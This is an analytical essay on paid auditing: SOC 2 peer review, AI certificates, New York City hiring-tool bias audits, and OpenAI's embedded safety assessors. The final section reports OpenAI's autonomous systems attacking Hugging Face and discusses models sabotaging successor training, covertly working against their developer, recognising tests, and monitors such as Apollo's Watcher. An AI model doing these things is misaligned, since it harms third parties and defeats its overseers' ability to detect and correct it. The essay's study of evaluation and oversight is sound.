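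Peer review was supposed to catch bad auditors. AICPA requires each enrolled firm to undergo a review every three years (*Peer Review Summary*, 2025). Another accounting firm examines a selection of its work and grades it as a pass, a pass with deficiencies or a fail (Secureframe, *AICPA peer review*). The firm under review normally chooses and pays its reviewer, just as audit clients pay their auditors. A new firm can also sell reports before its first review (Lema, *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*).

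Reviewers could also miss copying because they often looked at a single SOC 2 file. In May 2026, the AICPA told them that one file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Reviewers should now compare several reports, often about five, if audit timelines look unreasonably short or they see other warning signs. Since June, AICPA staff have planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early to offer help.

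Checking five reports is enough to expose wholesale copying. If a firm copied 80% of its reports, a random five would include at least two copies more than 99% of the time, compared with about 26% of the time if it copied only 20%. The AICPA could detect copying more reliably by collecting every SOC 2 report in confidence and using a program to search for repeated test results. DeepDelver did essentially the same search on the leaked files.

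Some people in the trade think the AICPA was more unwilling than unable to act. The compliance vendor Probo claims in *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) that people repeatedly reported audit firms for meaningless reports, and that the firms kept their licences. Probo competes with Delve and gives no details that would let an outsider check this. Oliver, a CPA, argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that the AICPA has to police the use of its logo. The AICPA can discipline its members, but state boards control licences. The AICPA also promotes SOC 2 on its members' behalf, which may make it slow to publicise failures. O'Brien's remark in February shows that people close to the AICPA already knew what copied reports looked like.

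### Certificates for AI

AI companies can now buy certificates through much the same channels. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 for how an organisation manages AI, requires policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. Thoropass, for instance, offers audits against both ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2, and lets customers reuse evidence from one for the other.

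Private certification companies issue the certificates, not the international bodies that wrote the standard. National accreditation bodies check many of these companies. The AI company chooses its certifier and pays for the audit. Anthropic, for example, obtained a certificate from Schellman in January 2025. A certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter annual audits between the full ones.

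A buyer may see less than with SOC 2. The certificate lists the company, the certifier, the dates and which products or departments the audit covered. The company may also share a list of which of the standard's controls it applies and why it leaves out the others. It normally keeps the full audit report private, so a buyer can't see how the auditor tested a control or what problems the auditor found, and two buyers couldn't detect copied results by comparing certificates.

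Even a scrupulous audit of this kind doesn't show that a model is safe. The auditor might confirm that a company assesses the risk of its chatbot giving dangerous medical advice without asking the chatbot any medical questions. A buyer who wants to know how the chatbot answers such questions also needs test results.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also arranges insurance for AI agents, created the AIUC-1 standard. It requires technical tests of the agent as well as a review of the company's procedures. The company seeking certification pays for the process, an approved auditor examines the company, and AIUC issues the certificate. In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that they call the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines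 a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026).

The link to insurance could make AIUC stricter than an ordinary certifier. An insurer that has to pay when a certified agent leaks customer data has a reason to find the fault first. That reason is weaker the more of the loss AIUC passes on to other insurers. AIUC also earns more when more companies get certified, and a buyer can't tell from the certificate alone which incentive is stronger.

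The allegations against Delve give buyers a reason to ask for the auditor's tests and results for the particular agent they plan to use. Even if true, the allegations don't show that anyone is selling copied AI certificates. AIUC and the larger certifiers could let an outside researcher compare reports from many companies under a confidentiality agreement, so that finding copied results wouldn't depend on an exposed spreadsheet.

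## Paid bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has required employers to have a yearly bias audit before they can use certain software to screen job applicants. Employers must also publish a summary of the results, whereas SOC 2 reports are shared privately. Most of the auditors are consultants, and the employer or the software's vendor chooses and pays them. Two vendors, HireVue and Pymetrics, had commissioned audits before any law required them to, on very different terms.

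### The impact ratio

The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. A group's selection rate is the number of its members selected divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is:

(24 ÷ 100) ÷ (40 ÷ 100) = 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.6

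US employment regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes this threshold, known as the four-fifths rule, as a convention rather than a formal regulation. An employer can sometimes justify a lower ratio, and a higher one doesn't guarantee that a hiring process is legal.

### HireVue hires ORCAA

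HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and games. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, complained to the FTC that HireVue's use of AI was unfair and deceptive, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021). HireVue denied breaking the law. In 2020 it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, who had written a book criticising harmful algorithms.

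ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, ready-made assessments for people starting their careers. HireVue chose which use to submit, though ORCAA had encouraged it to pick a difficult one. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, one of its clients, and groups representing minority and neurodivergent candidates. It then discussed their concerns with HireVue and reviewed the company's documents.

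The work uncovered at least one problem. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. Minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know." HireVue closed the gap by scoring these answers automatically. ORCAA's report gives no figures on whether the candidates did better or worse as a result.

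Other parts of the audit relied on HireVue's own statements. ORCAA did not check whether the company had made the promised fixes. It also accepted HireVue's assurances about data security, which the company supported with certifications including a SOC 2 report.

ORCAA concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but warned that this was "not a comprehensive audit". HireVue (2021) quoted the first statement in a press release and called the audited case "representative", although ORCAA's report says it was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business. Anyone who read the report could see the discrepancy, but they had to download it from HireVue, where *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) directed ORCAA's readers. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) asked whether such audits reduce bias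 or are "simply good PR". HireVue's audit seems to have reduced bias somewhat and also served as PR.

### Northeastern University's contract with Pymetrics

Pymetrics, a start-up, asked job applicants to play twelve games and compared their play with that of an employer's best workers. The company said it checked every model against the four-fifths rule before an employer used it. A team from Northeastern University tested this claim in the summer of 2020. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the terms of the audit in unusual detail.

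Pymetrics paid the university the full research grant before the team delivered its findings, so the company couldn't withhold money over a bad result. The team had considered working for free, but worried that this would set a standard few other auditors could afford to meet. The contract gave Pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before the team discussed it publicly. Pymetrics could read drafts, but the team had the final say over what it published.

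| | HireVue's audit | Pymetrics' audit |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | ORCAA, a consultancy | Northeastern University |
| Who paid | HireVue; the report doesn't give the fee | Pymetrics, through a grant to the university |
| Who set the scope | HireVue chose the use to examine | Both sides, in a contract signed beforehand |
| Evidence | Documents and interviews | Source code, data, documents and a live demonstration |
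| What was published | ORCAA's report, on HireVue's website | The contract, the budget, an academic paper and most of the final report |
| What stayed private | HireVue's internal documents | Source code, data, manuals and one section of the report |

The university team didn't tell Pymetrics which tests it would run. It tried and failed to get a biased model past the company's checks by feeding in manipulated data. A Pymetrics employee could still have released a model without checking it, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The team concluded that Pymetrics had passed the audit.

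That verdict was narrower than it sounds. The team had agreed not to question Pymetrics' choice of the four-fifths rule or to examine combined groups such as Black women. It also didn't study whether the games predicted job performance, or audit the company's later checks on real applicants. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, although according to the paper they didn't change the audit's methods or results. *Algorithm Audits*, the team's page of documents, shows that the lead auditor, Christo Wilson, also had to promise not to take a job with any of Pymetrics' competitors.

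Publication rights were probably the most valuable part of the contract. The team published the contract's terms, so readers can see what Pymetrics paid for and what the team agreed to leave out. Evaluators of the most advanced AI models, including the outside assessors who work inside OpenAI, negotiate over similar terms. But both HireVue and Pymetrics had volunteered, and a vendor that expected a bad result could have declined to hire an auditor. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined the early audits and concluded that auditing alone would not produce accountability.

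### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City requires bias audits for some hiring tools. An employer may use such a tool only if it was audited within the past year, and the audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The published summary must include the number of applicants in each group and the source of the data. Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

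The auditor can't work for the employer or vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to build or use the tool. But the city doesn't approve auditors, and vendors may arrange audits for their customers to use. For example, HireVue (2023) announced that it had hired DCI Consulting Group to audit its algorithms under the proposed rules.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In an example the city invented to explain its rules, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating the law, though it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

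The law's definition also leaves out many tools. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and each of two interviews 30% therefore needs an audit, but one that gives the same tool's score 40% and a single interview 60% does not. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the definition. Groves and colleagues report that industry lobbying helped to narrow it.

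### A search of 391 employers

About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for jobs. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that the students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. In a separate study of the law, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, could identify only about 20 employers with published audits.

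The other 373 employers in the students' sample didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have posted an audit somewhere hard to find, or illegally kept it private. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for situations where investigators can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it hasn't.

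Employers also have a reason to keep quiet. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers who publish their results. The fines aren't trivial on paper. They are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of illegal use counts separately. A full year could cost as much as:

$500 + 364 × $1,500 = $546,500

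An employer has to pay a penalty only if the city finds a violation, and the city has relied mainly on complaints. It asks people who complain to give the name and type of the hiring tool, which an applicant who never received a notice probably doesn't know.

### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so others could check the analysis.

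They found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. That may seem to conflict with the students' study, in which 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8. But those came from 13 distinct reports with about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 71% of such reports would contain at least one:

1 − 0.96³⁰ ≈ 0.71

So employers did publish some unflattering results, and auditors were not simply producing clean reports for everyone.

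A more serious problem is that an audit can combine data from many employers. An invented example with two employers shows how this can hide bias:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Second employer | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

Something similar seems to have happened with Pymetrics. According to Classet, which sells hiring software, a Stanford-led team studied 4.1 million applications that Pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. Pymetrics's own audits, which combined all the jobs, showed no bias, but about one role in ten had a disparity large enough to attract federal scrutiny. This doesn't contradict the Northeastern team's audit, which examined the check Pymetrics ran on earlier players before releasing a model. The people who later applied for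 a particular job could be quite different from those players.

Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits were missing this information for some people. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.9. It also assesses 50 people whose sex wasn't recorded. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 150, and the ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues did this kind of calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. That assumes everyone with missing data belonged to one group, which is unlikely. When they assumed the same mix of groups as among the other applicants, 28% of the ratios could fall below 0.8.

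For tools that give scores, the law also requires audits to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, which employers may not care about. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and they are 14 men and 6 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.43. An audit could report only the first ratio and still follow the rules.

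Auditors may use test data when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports did so. In some of these, the auditor had made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores can be used to check the auditor's formulas, but they can't show whether the hiring tool is biased.

The researchers also found what appeared to be the same results in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. DCI had done all of these audits, which covered HireVue's tools. Local Law 144 lets employers share an audit, so this isn't evidence of the kind of copying alleged at Delve. But a JetBlue applicant can't tell how many of the people in the company's audit had applied there.

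### Auditors and their clients

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Auditors said they had great difficulty getting data. The employer is responsible for the audit but usually rents the tool, so the vendor may hold the records and control access to the model. The law places no duty on the vendor, and an auditor who demands more than the vendor wants to provide may lose the job.

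Auditors also help clients work out whether the law applies to them. Their incentives conflict here, because saying that it applies may sell an audit, but a client that hoped to avoid one may prefer to hear that it doesn't. In nine of the interviews, auditors called the four-fifths rule a flawed target that they still had to address to satisfy clients. The law doesn't mention the rule, but clients wanted to know whether their results might get them into legal trouble.

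The interviews show that auditors felt this pressure, but not how often it changed a result. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and the people who accepted may have been more critical of the law than those who didn't. Auditors would also get more work from a broader law, so their complaints about its scope warrant some caution.

Consultants have shared their methods fairly freely, since clients still need someone to apply them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, sets out criteria for these audits. The audit company Eticas sells software that helps employers comply, but its staff also criticised the law's metrics and data rules in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). Evidence from individual audits is harder to obtain because the law requires employers to publish only a summary, so outsiders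 who know an auditor's stated methods still can't usually repeat a particular audit.

### Enforcement after the state's review

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the department had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The violations were only potential because the Comptroller faced some of the same uncertainty about the law's scope as the students, but the gap suggests that the department had missed problems that another reviewer could see.

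The Comptroller also criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed bias audits. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. They work for DCI, which gets more business if employers expect stricter enforcement.

The department has since become more active overall. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the FTC. It isn't clear how much of this activity has gone into Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in June 2025, and no fine seems to have become public since.

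Illinois law, by contrast, has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that discriminate, and has required them to tell people when they use it, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). An employer there can break the law if its tool discriminates, even if it has made every required disclosure.

### Would a different payer have helped?

The law's narrow definition, the discretion it leaves to employers and its weak enforcement probably explain most of its failure. Gujarat's reform, which assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, would not have fixed these faults in the law and its administration. Auditors would still have calculated the same ratios from the same pooled data, with the same applicants missing. Employers could still have decided that their tools were exempt, and could have kept using a tool with a ratio of 0.33.

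Auditors' commercial interests matter more where the rules leave them a choice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They have even had some choice in how they apply the formula. If a tool selects 50% of one group, 40% of white men and 36% of white women, the ratio for white women is 0.72 when the auditor compares them with the top group, as the rules require, but 0.9 when the auditor compares them with white men. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, which means that the auditors of those tools hadn't used the top group. Auditors seem to have disagreed about whether very small groups should count, so this doesn't prove that they were favouring clients.

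One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Both findings are consistent with an auditor trying to please its clients, but failed audits may also have gone unpublished, because an employer that receives a bad result can stop using the tool and then has no duty to publish the audit. Almost all the employers with reports for both 2023 and 2024 kept their auditor, which could mean that the auditor was lenient or just that it was competent.

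Nobody has repeated these audits with the original data, the way engineers in Gujarat repeated the pollution readings, so the effect of client payment is unknown. The city could measure it by requiring employers to submit the data behind each audit and having a second auditor recalculate a random sample. If the city also collected unpublished audits, it could see how often employers stopped using a tool after a bad result.

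## OpenAI's embedded assessors and the dispute over their independence

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". New York City bars bias auditors from having a financial interest in the companies they audit, but no such law covers evaluators of OpenAI's most advanced models, so they and OpenAI settle the terms by contract. The embedded assessors can see more than earlier outside testers could, but OpenAI decides what they see and can ask them to remove material from their reports. Critics also object that some evaluators have business or personal ties to the companies they assess.

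### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, their tests covered subjects such as deception, hacking and planning laboratory work, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model comes too late. Its main example is an incident earlier in 2026, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo writes that testers who saw only the final version couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage while only the developer's staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. That risk depends partly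 on procedures that outside testers can't inspect, such as whether the developer monitors every copy of the model.

Models have also become better at recognising tests. Apollo Research, whose *Scheming research* lists its past assessments for AI developers, declined to give a formal verdict on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model remarked so often that it was probably in a test that Apollo could learn little from its good behaviour. An embedded evaluator can instead look at what a model did while employees used it for real work.

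Apollo gains from this argument, since embedding gives it access it can't get any other way. But anyone can see, without trusting Apollo, that testing the final model reveals little about how the developer supervised earlier versions.

### Four organisations, four jobs

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions of the four jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* each add details about its own organization's job.

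| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice | Study what happens inside models during training | Look for misbehaviour in one large training run, then probably test OpenAI's monitoring | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
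| Length | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks from early December |
| Kind of organisation | Research group that also sells software | Venture-funded company | Nonprofit | Nonprofit |
| Payment from OpenAI | Tools and computing; any fee is unclear | Unclear | METR hasn't charged developers for past evaluations | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Other income | Grants and a monitoring product | Investors and customers | Donations | Donations |
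| Publication | Two reports, with redactions if OpenAI requests them | Findings as the work progresses | Developers approved the non-public details in its last joint report | One report, with redactions if OpenAI requests them and no results on internal-only models |

Of the embedded assessors, Goodfire has the job least like an audit. It specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to monitor and correct training runs. Mowshowitz remarks that this seems a lot like contract work, which seems right. Goodfire could well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't an independent judge of training runs that it helps to fix.

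METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR can test versions of the model saved at different points and search the records of what the model did. It chooses what to look for within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to.

The four tasks overlap little, so readers will rarely get a second opinion on any finding. OpenAI could allow repeat checks like those in Gujarat by letting Apollo and METR look for the same behaviour in the same training run without seeing each other's results first.

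### What the assessors may see and publish

Transluce has published the most detailed terms. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that is normally available only to OpenAI's employees. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They can also read selected internal tests, many records of past training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce may ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

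Each person Transluce sends also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, because these people will see valuable secrets. But the approval requirement lets the company under assessment decide who counts as independent of it, and a company could use that power to keep out a tough critic.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Transluce can also go directly to the committee, which will receive the unredacted report. The committee isn't neutral, because the Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, but it lets Transluce bypass any executive who might want to suppress a finding.

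Transluce controls what its public report says, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information", and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The first exception could cover nearly everything an embedded assessor learns, since assessors are embedded to see what isn't public. The second keeps the public from learning about the models that Apollo says may pose some of the worst risks. In a hypothetical case where OpenAI's tests catch 90% of deceptive behaviour in a released model but only 50% in a newer internal one, Transluce could publish the first figure but could share the second only with the committee.

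Apollo Research's terms for its two reports are similar. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can describe the limits of its work, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". A reader who learns that OpenAI removed the evidence for an alarming conclusion can't check the conclusion, but can ask OpenAI about it.

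OpenAI had set out seven principles for outside assessors in September, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. They include giving the developer time to fix problems before publication. Pymetrics had a similar right, limited to 30 days. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the pilot's protocols. A cooling-off period requires people to wait before moving between an inspector and a company it inspected. This reduces the temptation to write a favorable report in the hope of a job, but a long wait may deter good people from becoming evaluators.

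### Conversations with OpenAI's staff

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help an outside researcher find blind spots. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Von Arx said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

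Apollo also can't publish an employee's claim unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has independent proof. OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule, because an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. But employees who aren't on the approved list can't easily raise a concern quietly, because OpenAI will find out about the conversation.

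In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, had broken its rules on such information. The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they had worked within the company's norms at the time. They wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and no longer knew where the limits were. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders can't tell which account of the dismissals is right, but in either case, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs over sensitive information will probably be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

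### Altman's promise and Apollo's complaint

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and Apollo announced the arrangement as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. He was still glad that OpenAI was running the pilot voluntarily and with credible partners.

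OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Both sides can be right, since the assessors may see very sensitive material but only a small part of what an employee could see.

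The argument sharpened in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a mischaracterisation of the access the company had initially intended to give. Chen also said OpenAI was disappointed at an "attempt to influence decision making" while discussions continued.

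OpenAI's description of the job is consistent with both readings. For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo "selected" models, training versions and records, which OpenAI chooses. But Apollo set out to assess four broad claims: that training didn't encourage models to undermine their safeguards, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it while staff were using them, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Examining one part of one model's training would show little about most of these claims.

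Suppose that training has ten stages, and that there is a 20% chance that exactly one of them rewarded the model for evading its safeguards. Apollo examines one stage so thoroughly that it would certainly find the problem there, and finds nothing. The chance that the problem exists somewhere is now:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18

A flawless inspection of one stage reduces the risk only from 20% to about 18%. Nightingale's researchers similarly wrote in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Apollo and OpenAI were still in talks in early December, so Apollo may yet get more access.

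Faisal notes that OpenAI has argued against publicly led oversight, saying that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate leading models but that outside organisations such as Apollo have it. A pilot that looks thorough therefore has political value to OpenAI even if the assessors see little.

### The evaluators' own standards

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of twelve research organisations. On September 18, six days after Altman's promise, it published an open letter on how AI companies should embed evaluators. More than 100 people have signed the letter.

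The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed the letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Staff of the evaluators METR and Transluce also signed it, so some evaluators helped promote the conditions by which others will judge them.

Transluce's terms meet some of the letter's conditions and fall short of others.

| The open letter asks for | Transluce's pilot |
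|---|---|
| Evaluators that no leading AI company owns or governs, and that do no other significant business with the company | Transluce is an independent nonprofit |
| No payment that depends on the findings | No payment |
| The same access as highly privileged employees | Selected models, tests and records |
| Redactions only for a limited time, to protect critical interests such as security and privacy | Redactions of any non-public information, if OpenAI requests them |
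| Prompt, unfiltered contact with the company's board | Direct access to a board committee |
| Openness about the terms | Transluce has published the main terms and will report refused requests |

The letter also calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. This is the hardest condition for a single contract to meet, because OpenAI can't guarantee that Transluce's donors will keep funding it.

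The forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their findings. METR used AEF-1 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Several AI developers gave METR access to their best internal models for the report and approved which non-public details METR could disclose. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its work at OpenAI.

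AEF-1 bars the developer from exercising "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator and requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. Many ties that fall short of control are therefore allowed as long as the evaluator discloses them.

### Selling a monitoring product

Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes Watcher, a product for companies whose programmers use AI agents to write code. One part watches the agents as they work and blocks undesirable actions. Another analyses records of past work to find out what went wrong. Apollo's researchers and its product team share what they learn.

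At OpenAI, Apollo is assessing whether the company's safeguards would detect a model that worked against its developers. If Apollo reports that such safeguards miss a lot, some readers may conclude that they need a product like Apollo's Watcher. But if Apollo hopes to sell Watcher to OpenAI, it has a reason to soften its criticism. There is no sign that either incentive has affected Apollo's work. Cisco is in a similar position, since it sells both a test for AI systems and the guardrail that fixes what the test finds.

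Watcher also helps Apollo's independence, because income from hundreds of ordinary companies would make Apollo less reliant on a few donors and the goodwill of a few AI developers. The six people inside OpenAI could stay out of Watcher's development and sales for a period after the pilot. That would also reassure OpenAI, which presumably doesn't want details of its monitoring ending up in someone else's product. If OpenAI became a large Watcher customer, Apollo would no longer meet the open letter's condition on other business.

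### A rival's investment in Goodfire

Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, one of OpenAI's assessors is partly owned by OpenAI's closest competitor. Anthropic could gain if Goodfire published something damaging about OpenAI, or if Anthropic learned through Goodfire how OpenAI trains its models. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI presumably considered the risk acceptable, since it let Goodfire in.

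OpenAI may have an even stronger tie to Goodfire than Anthropic does. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's founders care about their independence. But Goodfire may expect another offer after recently discussing such a price with OpenAI, which gives it a reason to keep the relationship friendly. Anthropic's stake doesn't cancel this out, because a harsh bias on one question and a lenient bias on another would make the report wrong on both.

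These ties would matter a lot if Goodfire were publicly assessing OpenAI, but they matter less for its actual job because OpenAI's researchers can test its suggestions.

### When access is the payment

OpenAI has previously offered assessors funding or subsidised computing, and says that payment never depends on the results, according to Stan Ventures, a marketing company that summarised the rules. An assessor that refuses payment has one less incentive to please the developer, but still has little to report without access to unreleased models. The developer can withdraw that access as easily as a client can dismiss an auditor.

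Suppose a nonprofit evaluator charges nothing, but expects next year's assessment of the same developer to attract $3 million in donations. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that assessment from 10% to 40%, its expected cost is:

(0.4 − 0.1) × $3 million = $900,000

The evaluator's staff also lose the chance to study the most capable models, which money can't easily replace because few other places offer it. But donors who pay for independent scrutiny may give more to an evaluator that has stood up to a developer. An evaluator with a reputation for leniency could lose both its donors and its best researchers.

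Transluce's pilot creates this kind of dependence. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second assessment. OpenAI could reduce the pressure by signing a contract for that assessment before it sees the first report.

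Apollo's complaint in December is some evidence that evaluators will criticise a company they depend on. Apollo made the complaint publicly while negotiating with OpenAI, and the people who control its access replied sharply. However, Apollo was asking for more access, which is in its own interest. Publishing a damaging finding about a model, with nothing to gain from OpenAI, would be a harder test of its independence.

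### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many evaluators belong to the same network as the companies they assess. Wealthy people who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how readers would feel about similar arrangements for oil or tobacco. People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, and on December 3 he published a second article about the gaps he found in it.

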